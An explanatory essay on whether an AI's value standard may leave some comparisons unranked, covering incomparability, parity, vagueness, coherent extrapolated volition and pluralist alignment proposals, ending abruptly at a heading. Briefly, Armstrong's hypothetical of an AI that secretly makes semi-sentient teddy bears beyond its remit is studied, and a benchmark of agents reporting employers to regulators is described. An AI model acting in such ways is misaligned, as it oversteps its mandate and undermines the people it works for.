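# Should an AI's Value Judgments Be Allowed to Return No Verdict?

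## What does it mean for a value judgment to return no verdict?

A value judgment compares things by how good they are, such as two careers, or a frank reply and a gentle one. AI developers need their systems to act on many such judgments, so they give each system an alignment target, a standard of value for it to follow. They may write the standard down, have the system learn it from examples, or define it by a procedure, but in each case they usually assume that it can compare any two options. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a good standard would always do so, because people who think carefully about what matters sometimes find that they cannot rank their options.

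The best-known case is that of a pupil in occupied France, whom Sartre (1946) recalled in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived alone with him and had no other consolation. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving would serve a far larger cause but might achieve nothing, since he could be held in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre found no doctrine that settled the matter, and his advice was "You are free, therefore choose". Christianity tells people to love their neighbour, but both the mother and the soldiers had a claim to that love. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means, and the student risked doing so either way.

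The student's choice was hard partly because he didn't know what would happen. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) supposes that he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. Wang thinks the student would still find neither option better, and wouldn't call them equally good either.

### Why a score always produces an answer

A verdict is one of three answers to a comparison: the first option is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Someone who would be just as happy with an apple as with a banana has reached a verdict, because they have compared the two and found them equal. A standard returns no verdict when it gives none of these three answers.

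The usual ways of representing an AI's values always return a verdict. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. A reward function assigns a number to every step an agent takes, and the agent tries to get the largest total. Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so giving each option a single score yields a verdict on every pair. A standard preference ranking has no numbers, but it also compares every pair because it orders all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

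A total function gives an output for every input, while a partial function is undefined on some inputs, as 1/x is undefined at zero. A comparison is a function that takes two options and gives a verdict, so it can be total or partial. An engineer can turn a partial comparison into a total one by adding "no verdict" to its outputs. This doesn't change the values, but it lets the rest of the system detect when they don't settle a comparison.

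In decision theory, completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. We can compare options A and B by asking whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A. If both answers are yes, the options are equally good. If only one answer is yes, one option is better. If both answers are no, there is no verdict, and completeness rules out this case.

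John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles match the expected value of some utility function if and only if they obey four axioms, including completeness. Preferences that leave some options incomparable therefore have no such utility function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from this theorem to examine the claim, common in reinforcement learning, that all goals amount to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who writes down a reward function can express only goals that make all options comparable.

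Language models inherit the assumption through their training. A reward model learns to score an AI's outputs from comparisons made by people or other AIs, and developers then use the scores to train that AI. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) represent each reply as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the reward function gives every point a number. Although the function is trained on a finite list of compared pairs, it ranks all pairs, including those that were never compared. The data usually come from forced choices, which are questions that don't let the respondent decline to pick an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this practice as a basic flaw in current alignment methods.

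A standard that is not total can be incomplete in two ways. It may have no score for an outcome. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of the number four, which has no tastiness to measure. Or the standard may have no ranking for a pair of outcomes, even though it provides a good deal of information about each. A missing score prevents every comparison that depends on it, while a missing ranking may affect only one pair and can occur even when every outcome has a score on each separate value.

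### An example with honesty and kindness

Suppose someone shows an AI assistant the draft of a novel and asks for an opinion. The assistant could send reply A, which is frank and rather cold, or reply B, which is warm and leaves out the main faults. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 on honesty and kindness, and gives A (8, 3) and B (4, 7).

We can combine the two scores by giving honesty a weight w between 0 and 1 and kindness the remaining 1 − w. Reply A then totals 8w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 5w. Reply B totals 4w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 3w. A minus B is 8w − 4, which is negative when w is below 0.5 and positive when w is above it.

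Now suppose that no single weight is the right one. To give honesty a tenth of the weight would be a mistake, and so would giving it nine tenths, but any w from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. Each of these is an admissible weighting. The standard needs a rule for turning many weightings into one result, and a natural rule is unanimity:

- One reply is better if it scores at least as high under every admissible weighting and higher under at least one.
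- Two replies are equal if they score the same under every admissible weighting.
- If some admissible weightings favour one reply and some favour the other, there is no verdict.

Wang suggests a mechanism of this sort for AI agents. It builds on a model by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either. Under the rule, replies A and B get no verdict because B leads by 1.6 points at w = 0.3 and A leads by the same margin at w = 0.7.

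| Reply | Honesty, kindness | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 7) | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | – |
| A | (8, 3) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | no verdict |
| A+ | (8.5, 3.5) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | no verdict |
| A++ | (9, 4) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | no verdict |
| C | (10, 6) | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 | better |

The rows for A+ and A++ show how to tell "no verdict" from "equal". Reply A+ is half a point more honest and half a point kinder than A, so it beats A under every weight. If A and B were equal, anything better than A, including A+, would also be better than B. That is what happens if 0.5 is the only admissible weight: A and B tie at 5.5, and A+ scores 6.0. But if every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible, A+ still loses to B at the lower end, and so does A++, even though it beats A+ under every weight. Both of A's scores would have to rise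 by at least 1.6 points for A to match or beat B under every weight, because B leads by 1.6 at w = 0.3.

This is the small-improvement test, in which we improve one option slightly and see whether it is now better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, states the general argument behind it. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B cannot be equal, so none of the three verdicts (better, worse or equal) holds between them. In one of her examples, it may seem that neither a career in corporate law nor one in philosophy is better than the other, and that an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would not make law better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of the argument back to decision theorists of the 1950s. In the student's case, the small improvement would be a slightly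 larger contribution to the war, and Wang expects it would leave him just as undecided.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Many philosophers call such options "incommensurable" instead. Incomparability is always relative to the respect in which the options are being compared. For example, A beats B on honesty by 8 to 4 and B beats A on kindness by 7 to 3, so they are comparable on each of those values and incomparable only overall.

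Most of the ranking also stays intact when A and B are unranked. Reply C, with scores of (10, 6), beats B by at least 1.1 points under every admissible weighting, and it beats A too. An assistant that could write C could therefore choose it without ranking A against B.

### Four reasons for silence

The small-improvement test rules out equality, but it does not show why the standard gives no verdict. A judge who refuses to rank A and B, and still refuses when A+ replaces A, may have one of several reasons. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 fits three of them equally well, so they are easy to confuse.

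The judge may return no verdict simply because it lacks knowledge. It may not know a moral truth. Perhaps one weight is correct, say 0.62, and nobody has discovered it, in which case A is better than B by almost a point. The judge may also lack ordinary facts. If reply A makes a claim about the book trade that nobody has checked, its honesty score might be 8 or might be 4. More inquiry could supply the missing knowledge, and a judge who cannot wait can still reach a verdict by averaging over the possibilities. Someone who thinks every weight in the range equally likely would expect a weight of 0.5, rate A and B equal, and prefer A+ to both.

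The options may instead be incomparable, with no hidden weight to find. Wang imagines ethicists who agree on all the values at stake, are certain of their views, and agree that no single set of exact weights is correct. More research would not help them. Averaging looks arbitrary here, because 0.5 is just one admissible weighting among many and doesn't estimate anything. Philosophers dispute whether any options are incomparable, and some hold that one of the three verdicts is always true even when nobody can know which. Others attribute the lack of a verdict to vague words. *The small improvement argument (2008)* contends that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in terms such as "better than".

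Disagreement produces the same pattern for a different reason. Suppose the standard represents several people with firm opinions. One puts the weight at 0.3 and prefers B, while another puts it at 0.7 and prefers A. Each person has a verdict, so the gap exists only at the level of the group. A vote could fill it. If three people hold weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, reply A wins by two to one. A rule of unanimity would leave a large group with few verdicts because, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Their own model applies the mathematics of voting to principles instead of people, treating helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters.

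The remaining reason is that a case may fall outside the scope of the standard. The honesty and kindness standard, if written for replies to people, cannot rank two ways of compressing a file, because neither has a kindness score. Chang calls such things noncomparable, meaning that the comparison never starts rather than that it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers give these cases little attention because they do not matter for practical reasoning. They matter more for a reward model, which scores even kinds of input its makers never considered, and those scores look like any others.

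More than one of these reasons can apply to the same situation. Part of the difficulty for Sartre's student was missing knowledge, since he did not know whether he would ever reach England. He was also torn between what Sartre described as two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope, and more information would not have resolved that conflict.

### Judging and acting

A system that reaches no verdict may still have to act. Sartre made this point about people when he wrote that "if I do not choose, that is still a choice". If the student had never made up his mind, he would have gone on living with his mother. The assistant with the novel is in the same position. It can send A, send B, ask the author what kind of feedback would help, or send nothing, and each of these is an action that affects someone waiting for an answer.

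*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of human decisions that separates judgment from action. A person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. In the example, evaluation yields the scores (8, 3) and (4, 7). Weighing the values places C above both replies but leaves A and B unranked relative to each other. The decision must be based on this incomplete ranking, and requires a further rule if A and B are the only replies available.

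A system abstains when it withholds a verdict under a rule, whatever the reason, and defers when it also passes the decision to a person or another system. Deferring is sometimes impractical. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and create serious hazards. What a system should do when deferring is impractical is a separate question from whether its standard should be allowed to have gaps.

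The distinction also limits what anyone can learn about values by watching behaviour. Wang describes a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the two cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have begun without a preference and formed one by thinking further. The booking is the same in all three cases, so an AI that learns only from bookings cannot tell them apart.

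## Which proposals for an AI's goals leave some questions undecided?

A choice can mislead an AI even when the person choosing has a clear preference. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, which is actually in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

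In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should serve the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. The proposal includes an early attempt to say what an AI should do when people's values don't settle a question.

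### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky defined three measures of how far such a prediction falls short of a clear answer:

- Spread is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out in advance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person may not want the banana if it is there and may complain if it isn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. It is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would need long education and argument first, and long if they would find the wish incomprehensible.

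People's predicted wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. This differs from a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

The AI would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, because steering humanity into one narrow future closes off far more possibilities than ruling that future out. Yudkowsky therefore wanted spread, muddle and distance to weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't". Suppose the AI finds an 80% chance that people alive today, if they grew far beyond their present selves, would put a huge value on cheesecake for reasons they couldn't understand now. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes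 that exist.

The rule was stricter for a young AI, which "does not guess" when it detects too much spread and muddle. It leaves the problem pending and hands over to people by calling a programmer, suspending itself, or going through a controlled shutdown. This shows the programmers where the method could not produce an answer, which a guess would hide. However, Yudkowsky set no threshold and called the three measures ad hoc.

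He also wanted the AI to leave options open wherever humanity's future course is unpredictable, and to wait for people to decide. In a later comment, which the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes, he explained that "coherent" meant the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, and was never a prediction that their wishes would cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, gives an example in which nearly everyone agrees that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

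These rules handle missing knowledge and disagreement better than they handle incomparability. If Sartre's student could still go either way after learning everything relevant, the AI's prediction of his wish would be spread across both options, just as it would be if the AI had failed to predict him. The AI would hold back in both cases, but it couldn't tell from the spread alone whether more computing would help.

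Muddle, or inconsistency in a person's preferences, is a different problem. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person has a verdict on every pair but no favourite. An AI could ask which topping they would pick from all three at once, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Arbital lists refusing to have anything to do with them as an unhelpful response.

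#### What if nothing coheres?

According to Arbital, if predicted wishes fail to cohere in some places, the AI should ignore those places, but if they fail to cohere everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a bad method of prediction and should rethink it. This is reasonable for a wish as widespread as the wish not to be killed, since most people would suspect a method that found no agreement on it. But it also means that designers would blame a total lack of agreement on their own work before concluding that human values don't cohere. Arbital allows that if every reasonable method failed, the designers would need another idea of what it means to help people. It also warns against trying a dozen methods until one passes, since that one would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

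Arbital's proposal adds a last safeguard, a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity, based on the predicted wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the vote is no, the AI recalculates the result, leaving out the parts of people's predicted wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the second vote is also no, the AI shuts down safely.

Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky made his rules on coherence and influence optional. He had come to see CEV as a first procedure for asking humanity what kind of AI or institution it wanted, and thought the answer might be something other than CEV. A rule that demanded broad agreement could block the move to a better procedure, so the first procedure might include these rules only if they didn't hinder that move.

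Others doubt that humanity has a common volition. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must discover, calling it unhelpful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares CEV's interest in human flourishing but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. It aims for a messier world in which many actors pursue many goals. This allows for undecided questions, but it doesn't tell an AI how to recognise one.

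### Questions that nobody has settled

To leave the right options open, an AI has to know which options matter to people. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong describes a case that few people have thought about. An AI runs a company and has learned from examples to raise the company's share price. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that act as personal assistants, and it gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government then bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones in existence and gain great status from them, as the AI had planned.

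Armstrong separates two surprises in this story. The first is that the AI helped the shareholders in a way that destroyed the share price, but people could still compare the gain with the loss. The second is that the AI made the bears, and whether that was right is a new moral question. Armstrong says he would need to think more and know more to answer it, for example about whether the bears can suffer.

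Armstrong calls situations like this "morally underdefined". People's existing values still offer some guidance, and hardly anyone would conclude that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker instead. But their answer may depend on which comparison they think of first, such as pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue. Armstrong's favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid states to secede, but nobody had decided whether the president could stop them. Lincoln's predecessor held that the federal government could not stop them, but Lincoln claimed war powers to do so.

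Mistakes about such questions can be very large because some of them involve both an enormous possible good and an enormous possible harm. Armstrong's examples include computer emulations of human brains, which might end death but could also change people's personalities or lose a year of their memories. Another is the repugnant conclusion, the implication of some ethical theories that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Humanity might create that population and only then discover an argument against doing so.

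Armstrong thinks a superintelligence can't avoid questions about situations for which people lack even vague preferences. Suppose it plans an ordinary company and predicts that one employee will spend their salary on making the same teddy bears. It can hire that person or pay extra to avoid doing so, and either way it has taken a position on the bears. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to answer such questions rather than wait, and he concludes that it must learn to extend human values to new cases roughly as people do. His essay gives no test for detecting when a situation is beyond people's preferences.

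His argument is strongest for side effects, because every plan has them. It is weaker for large and irreversible steps, such as replacing humanity with emulations, because an AI could usually wait before taking them. Yudkowsky's higher standard for "do this" would apply to those steps in particular.

### Norms for a role

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would aim for what people would want after long reflection, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice. They also reject people's present preferences as the target for AI, because preferences come from a person's values and reasons, and they change. When someone's preferences change through drift or deliberate choice, the new ones aren't better informed than the old ones, so an AI can't choose between them on that basis.

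People also lack some preferences. A person may find two options incomparable, such as staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An AI with a complete ranking would rank the two options anyway, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that it would then steer people towards careers or forms of society that they had not come to prefer. They cite the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who argued that an AI's objectives should be uncertain, represented either as partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, or as probabilities spread over several complete rankings.

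Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people's preferences have gaps. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study by the economists Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Such choices can have causes other than gaps, but they show that inferring a complete ranking from behaviour is risky.

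Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow the norms of its role. In a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a single score does little harm. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, by recognizing that some choices are hard, helping the person make an informed choice, and staying agnostic about which option is best. It could explain to the would-be emigrant the likely income and the restrictions in each country, and leave the ranking to them.

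The norm thus specifies how the assistant should behave, but not which country to choose. It applies when the user's own values don't rank the options. The assistant has to detect this from its model of the user, and the user then decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name several ways to represent such gaps, including rewards with a separate score for each value. They also consider leaving out an AI's preferences between whole contexts, an idea they adapt from work on AIs that have no preference about when they are shut down.

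When an AI affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. Drivers can agree that self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome of a journey. Where people can't agree, the researchers suggest using the norms those people would hypothetically accept. If the AI has little effect on outsiders, each group can also run its own system on its own terms. The researchers admit that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI imposes serious costs on others, and hope that people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

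#### When the norms conflict

A role can contain the same conflicts that the norms were meant to avoid. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) examines AI agents in regulated industries, where an agent's training may favour protecting the public and a regulator may want it to report wrongdoing, while its employer's instructions require it to keep information inside the company. The benchmark treats no single behaviour as correct, so it measures how each model resolves the conflict. In Li's milder example from hospitals, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment, although both accept the same broad principles of medical ethics. An AI that works with both would need to know whose norms apply.

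The good assistant's norm for hard choices still works when one person has the right to decide, so these cases don't refute role-specific norms. The norm helps much less when people disagree about who has that right. More negotiation may not settle that disagreement fairly. Li supports negotiated norms but cites evidence that well-resourced groups can dominate the discussion.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also objects that people with unacceptable values might negotiate them into the standard. It proposes a floor of fixed constraints that an AI must never violate, with broad room for different values above it. This specifies where the standard leaves matters open. But a floor only sorts actions into forbidden and permitted, so an AI with two permitted actions needs something else to choose between them.

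### Can an AI live with plural values?

Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 start from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that don't all reduce to one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) adopts a strong version from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in which values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. Spizzirri argues that written principles don't remove this difficulty, because telling an AI to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it.

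Spizzirri also doubts that partial orders solve the problem. An AI could discard any option that another beats on every value, and treat the rest as incomparable. But it must eventually choose one of them. If it uses a hidden weighting, it reintroduces the common measure. If it picks arbitrarily, Spizzirri thinks it can no longer claim to be following human values. And if it asks a person every time, the method won't scale.

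The gaps in a partial standard can still be useful, even though an AI needs a further rule to decide how to act. An AI that picks arbitrarily among the options its standard leaves open has still used its values to reject the others, and it doesn't falsely claim that its choice was best. If it asks people instead, the burden on them depends on how often the choice among those options matters enough to ask about.

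Spizzirri's own remedy concerns how a standard changes. The "trap" is a standard that is no longer revised in response to the activity it governs. Such a standard becomes outdated because a widely used AI will change what its values mean. For example, developers might train an assistant to obtain consent, defined as explicit approval. If users become attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused, that definition no longer distinguishes free consent from manipulated consent. AI systems would therefore keep producing the kind of unsettled question that Armstrong describes.

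An "open specification" would keep revising the AI's objective and concepts through contact with people, and would resolve conflicts between values case by case. Spizzirri acknowledges that the AI would still have to choose when it acts, and that its values might drift in ways that are hard to detect. The proposal treats incomparability as a fact but does not include a way for the AI to report that it has no verdict.

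#### Looking for a way out of the conflict

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. They call for "thick" models of value, which record why a value matters and how it relates to others, whereas an ordinary preference ranking records only the order. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, people may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should take priority.

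One method they endorse for finding such values is moral graph elicitation. A language model asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to pick the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

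This can remove a conflict that came from describing values too crudely. The assistant with the novel might find that respect for the author calls for frankness about the plot and gentleness about the prose. But although Edelman and colleagues are pluralists, their procedure has no "undecided" result, and they don't say what should happen if no third value turns up or if the graph has no clear winner.

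*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proposes that an agent facing a dilemma examine more specific versions of its options before fixing a weight for each value. A dilemma arises when one action does better on one value and the alternative does better on another, as with replies A (8, 3) and B (4, 7) to the novelist. If the assistant finds a frank reply that also explains how to fix each fault, that reply might score (9, 8) and beat A and B on both values, whatever the weights. A theorem in the paper shows that refinement can resolve a dilemma if, roughly, the agent gives some probability to finding an option that beats the rest on every value. This condition is mild, but it doesn't guarantee success, and if the search fails, A and B are as hard to rank as before.

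Other pluralist work aims to show people the unresolved question. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that an assistant keep disagreements about values visible. When a user makes a claim about a contested value, the assistant should recognise it and not simply echo it. If the assistant changes its mind, the user should be able to tell whether it was persuaded or was just trying to please. The assistant may still hold its own view, and it could meet this standard while giving a verdict on every question.

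*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes another approach, in which different stakeholders set their own alignment targets. Nobody has to rank one group's values against another's, though each group's target may still give a verdict on every question. The conflict between groups' values returns when a single AI agent has to represent several parties.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats gaps more explicitly. It proposes letting people answer that two options are incomparable and replacing the AI's single payoff with a list of separate ones. Because people report the gap themselves, the AI doesn't have to infer it from their behaviour. But they would have to recognise incomparability, and they could easily confuse it with not yet knowing which option is better.

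## Are some questions of value without an answer?

People who say that two options are incomparable may only mean that they don't know which is better. Philosophers agree that some comparisons are hard, but they disagree about why. In the earlier example, an assistant must comment on a novel and cannot rank a frank reply A against a kind reply B. The five main accounts of such a case differ over whether "A is better than B" is true, false or neither. Chang uses this question to separate most of them.

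| Account | Is A better than B? | What "no verdict" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One of the three verdicts is true, but nobody knows which | The system's own ignorance |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that A is better | A borderline case of "better" |
| Incomparability | All three verdicts are false | A truth about the options |
| Parity | All three verdicts are false, but a fourth relation holds | Part of the truth |
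| Permissible rankings | It is reasonable to prefer A and reasonable to prefer B | A truth about which preferences are reasonable |

A system that ranks replies only when all admissible weightings agree will return no verdict on A and B whichever account is right, but what its developers should do next depends on the account. If the system lacks information about which is better, they should look for evidence. If "better" is vague, they may be free to make it more precise. If A and B are incomparable, there is no missing answer to find or flaw to fix.

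### Can silence be a complete answer?

*Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, traces much of the modern debate to a 1986 book by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz used the small-improvement test as the mark of incomparability and applied it to someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

Raz also had a reason to expect such cases. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. He didn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make choosing the money irrational. If he is right, a system that put a price on companionship would be wrong about what companionship is, and "no verdict" would be the correct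 and final answer. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

Chang agrees that all three verdicts can be false but thinks the two things may still be comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare those two. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. So as we go back up the series, Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

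*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses desserts to explain parity. If sorbet tastes better than mud, the difference between them has a size and favours the sorbet. If two desserts taste equally good, the difference is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie are on a par because they give very different pleasures that are roughly equal overall, so the difference between them has a size but favours neither.

Chang reserves "incomparable" for options with no positive relation between them. On the usual definition, which requires only that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, options on a par are incomparable too. The distinction matters to Chang because she thinks people can choose rationally between options on a par, but only arbitrarily, and outside reason, when no relation holds. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes parity as giving practical reason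 a "voice" in hard cases. Raz would not need a fourth relation to explain how such choices can be rational, because he thought a choice between incomparable options is justified if there are reasons for each.

The series of sculptors resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but if we keep going we end up with a single grain, which isn't a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's argument has the same flaw if "comparable with" is vague. If the phrase is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against Chang's opponents.

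Chang also admits an exception that affects AI systems. Her principle about small changes doesn't apply when a rule generates the comparisons, such as a rule that one situation is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Requiring all admissible weightings to agree is a rule of this kind. If we lower reply A's honesty score from 8, B becomes better under every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7 when the score drops from 5.72 to 5.71, so a change of one hundredth of a point is enough to produce a verdict. A system with this rule can leave options unranked, but it needs a further test to tell parity from the incomparability Raz described.

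Storing a range of scores for each option would not help. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Chang rejects this rule because it violates basic axioms of comparison, and the novel example shows how it can go wrong. Reply A scores between 4.5 and 6.5, depending on the weighting, while A+ scores between 5.0 and 7.0. The ranges overlap, so the rule doesn't rank A+ above A, even though A+ is more honest and kinder. The system has to compare the two replies under one weighting at a time.

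### Is "better" just a vague word?

John Broome, a moral philosopher, thinks hard comparisons are borderline cases. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end definitely aren't. Some colours in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder. Broome argues that "better" works the same way.

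He explains vagueness through "sharpenings", the precise meanings we could give a vague word. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In the novel example, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is a sharpening of "better overall". None of the three claims, that A is better, that B is better, or that they are equal, is definitely true. But it is definitely true that one of them holds, because one of them holds at every weight. Raz would call that last claim false. So the two philosophers could use the same arithmetic and disagree about what the result means.

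Broome once gave a general argument against Raz's position. Suppose that A is definitely not better than B, but it is borderline whether B is better than A. B then has the stronger claim to being better, and under Broome's "collapsing principle" this is enough to make B definitely better, so the case is not borderline after all. A zone of truly incomparable options would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, because a blurred edge would contain such cases. The edges of "better" are not sharp, so Broome concluded that there could be no such zone.

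Luke Elson persuaded Broome that the principle isn't true in general. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't care how large they are. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is borderline whether France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson still defends Broome's conclusion without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons.

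Broome now puts more weight on a puzzle about Sartre's student. Suppose someone offers the student fairly safe passage to England, and he decides to stay with his mother. The next day the safe route has closed, and he accepts a more dangerous passage. He ends up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. If staying is truly incomparable with both, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the comparison is instead vague, then on every sharpening either the safe passage was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous passage. So he definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no fact about which one.

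In another chapter of the collection, Chang objects that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a choice between careers. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can simply decide to call him bald. But someone torn between investment banking and interior design can't resolve the choice by declaring banking better. Similarly, if a developer set the weight on honesty at 0.5 to get rid of a gap, the system would return a verdict, but the developer would have no more reason than before to believe it. The objection is stronger for careers than for holidays, where a stipulation may be all anyone wants.

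### When either preference is reasonable

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value through preferences. One option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. A person's preferences must also fit together into one permissible ranking. Rabinowicz uses this requirement to answer the puzzle about the student. The student may prefer staying to the safe passage, or the dangerous passage to staying, but not both, because he must also prefer the safe passage to the dangerous one. Broome replies that the student might have changed his mind overnight, which reason allows.

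Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz extended this model to allow for degrees. Each admissible weighting in the novel example produces one permissible ranking. If we count all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 equally, 50% of them rank A above B, about 66% rank A+ above B, and about 81% rank A++ above B. None of these pairs gets a verdict, but A++ comes much closer than A to being better than B. This weakens another of Broome's arguments, that vagueness explains such gradual improvement more easily than true incomparability does. However, the extended model needs a way to count the weightings, and equal counting is only one choice.

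The accounts can also be combined. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability, and shows how to add vagueness to a model that contains both. Combining them seems right for the novel. Nobody could say exactly where the admissible weights stop, so 0.29 may be neither definitely admissible nor definitely inadmissible. Replies A and B would then be truly incomparable, while a reply that loses to B only at the edge of the range would be a borderline case.

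### Uncertainty as the default

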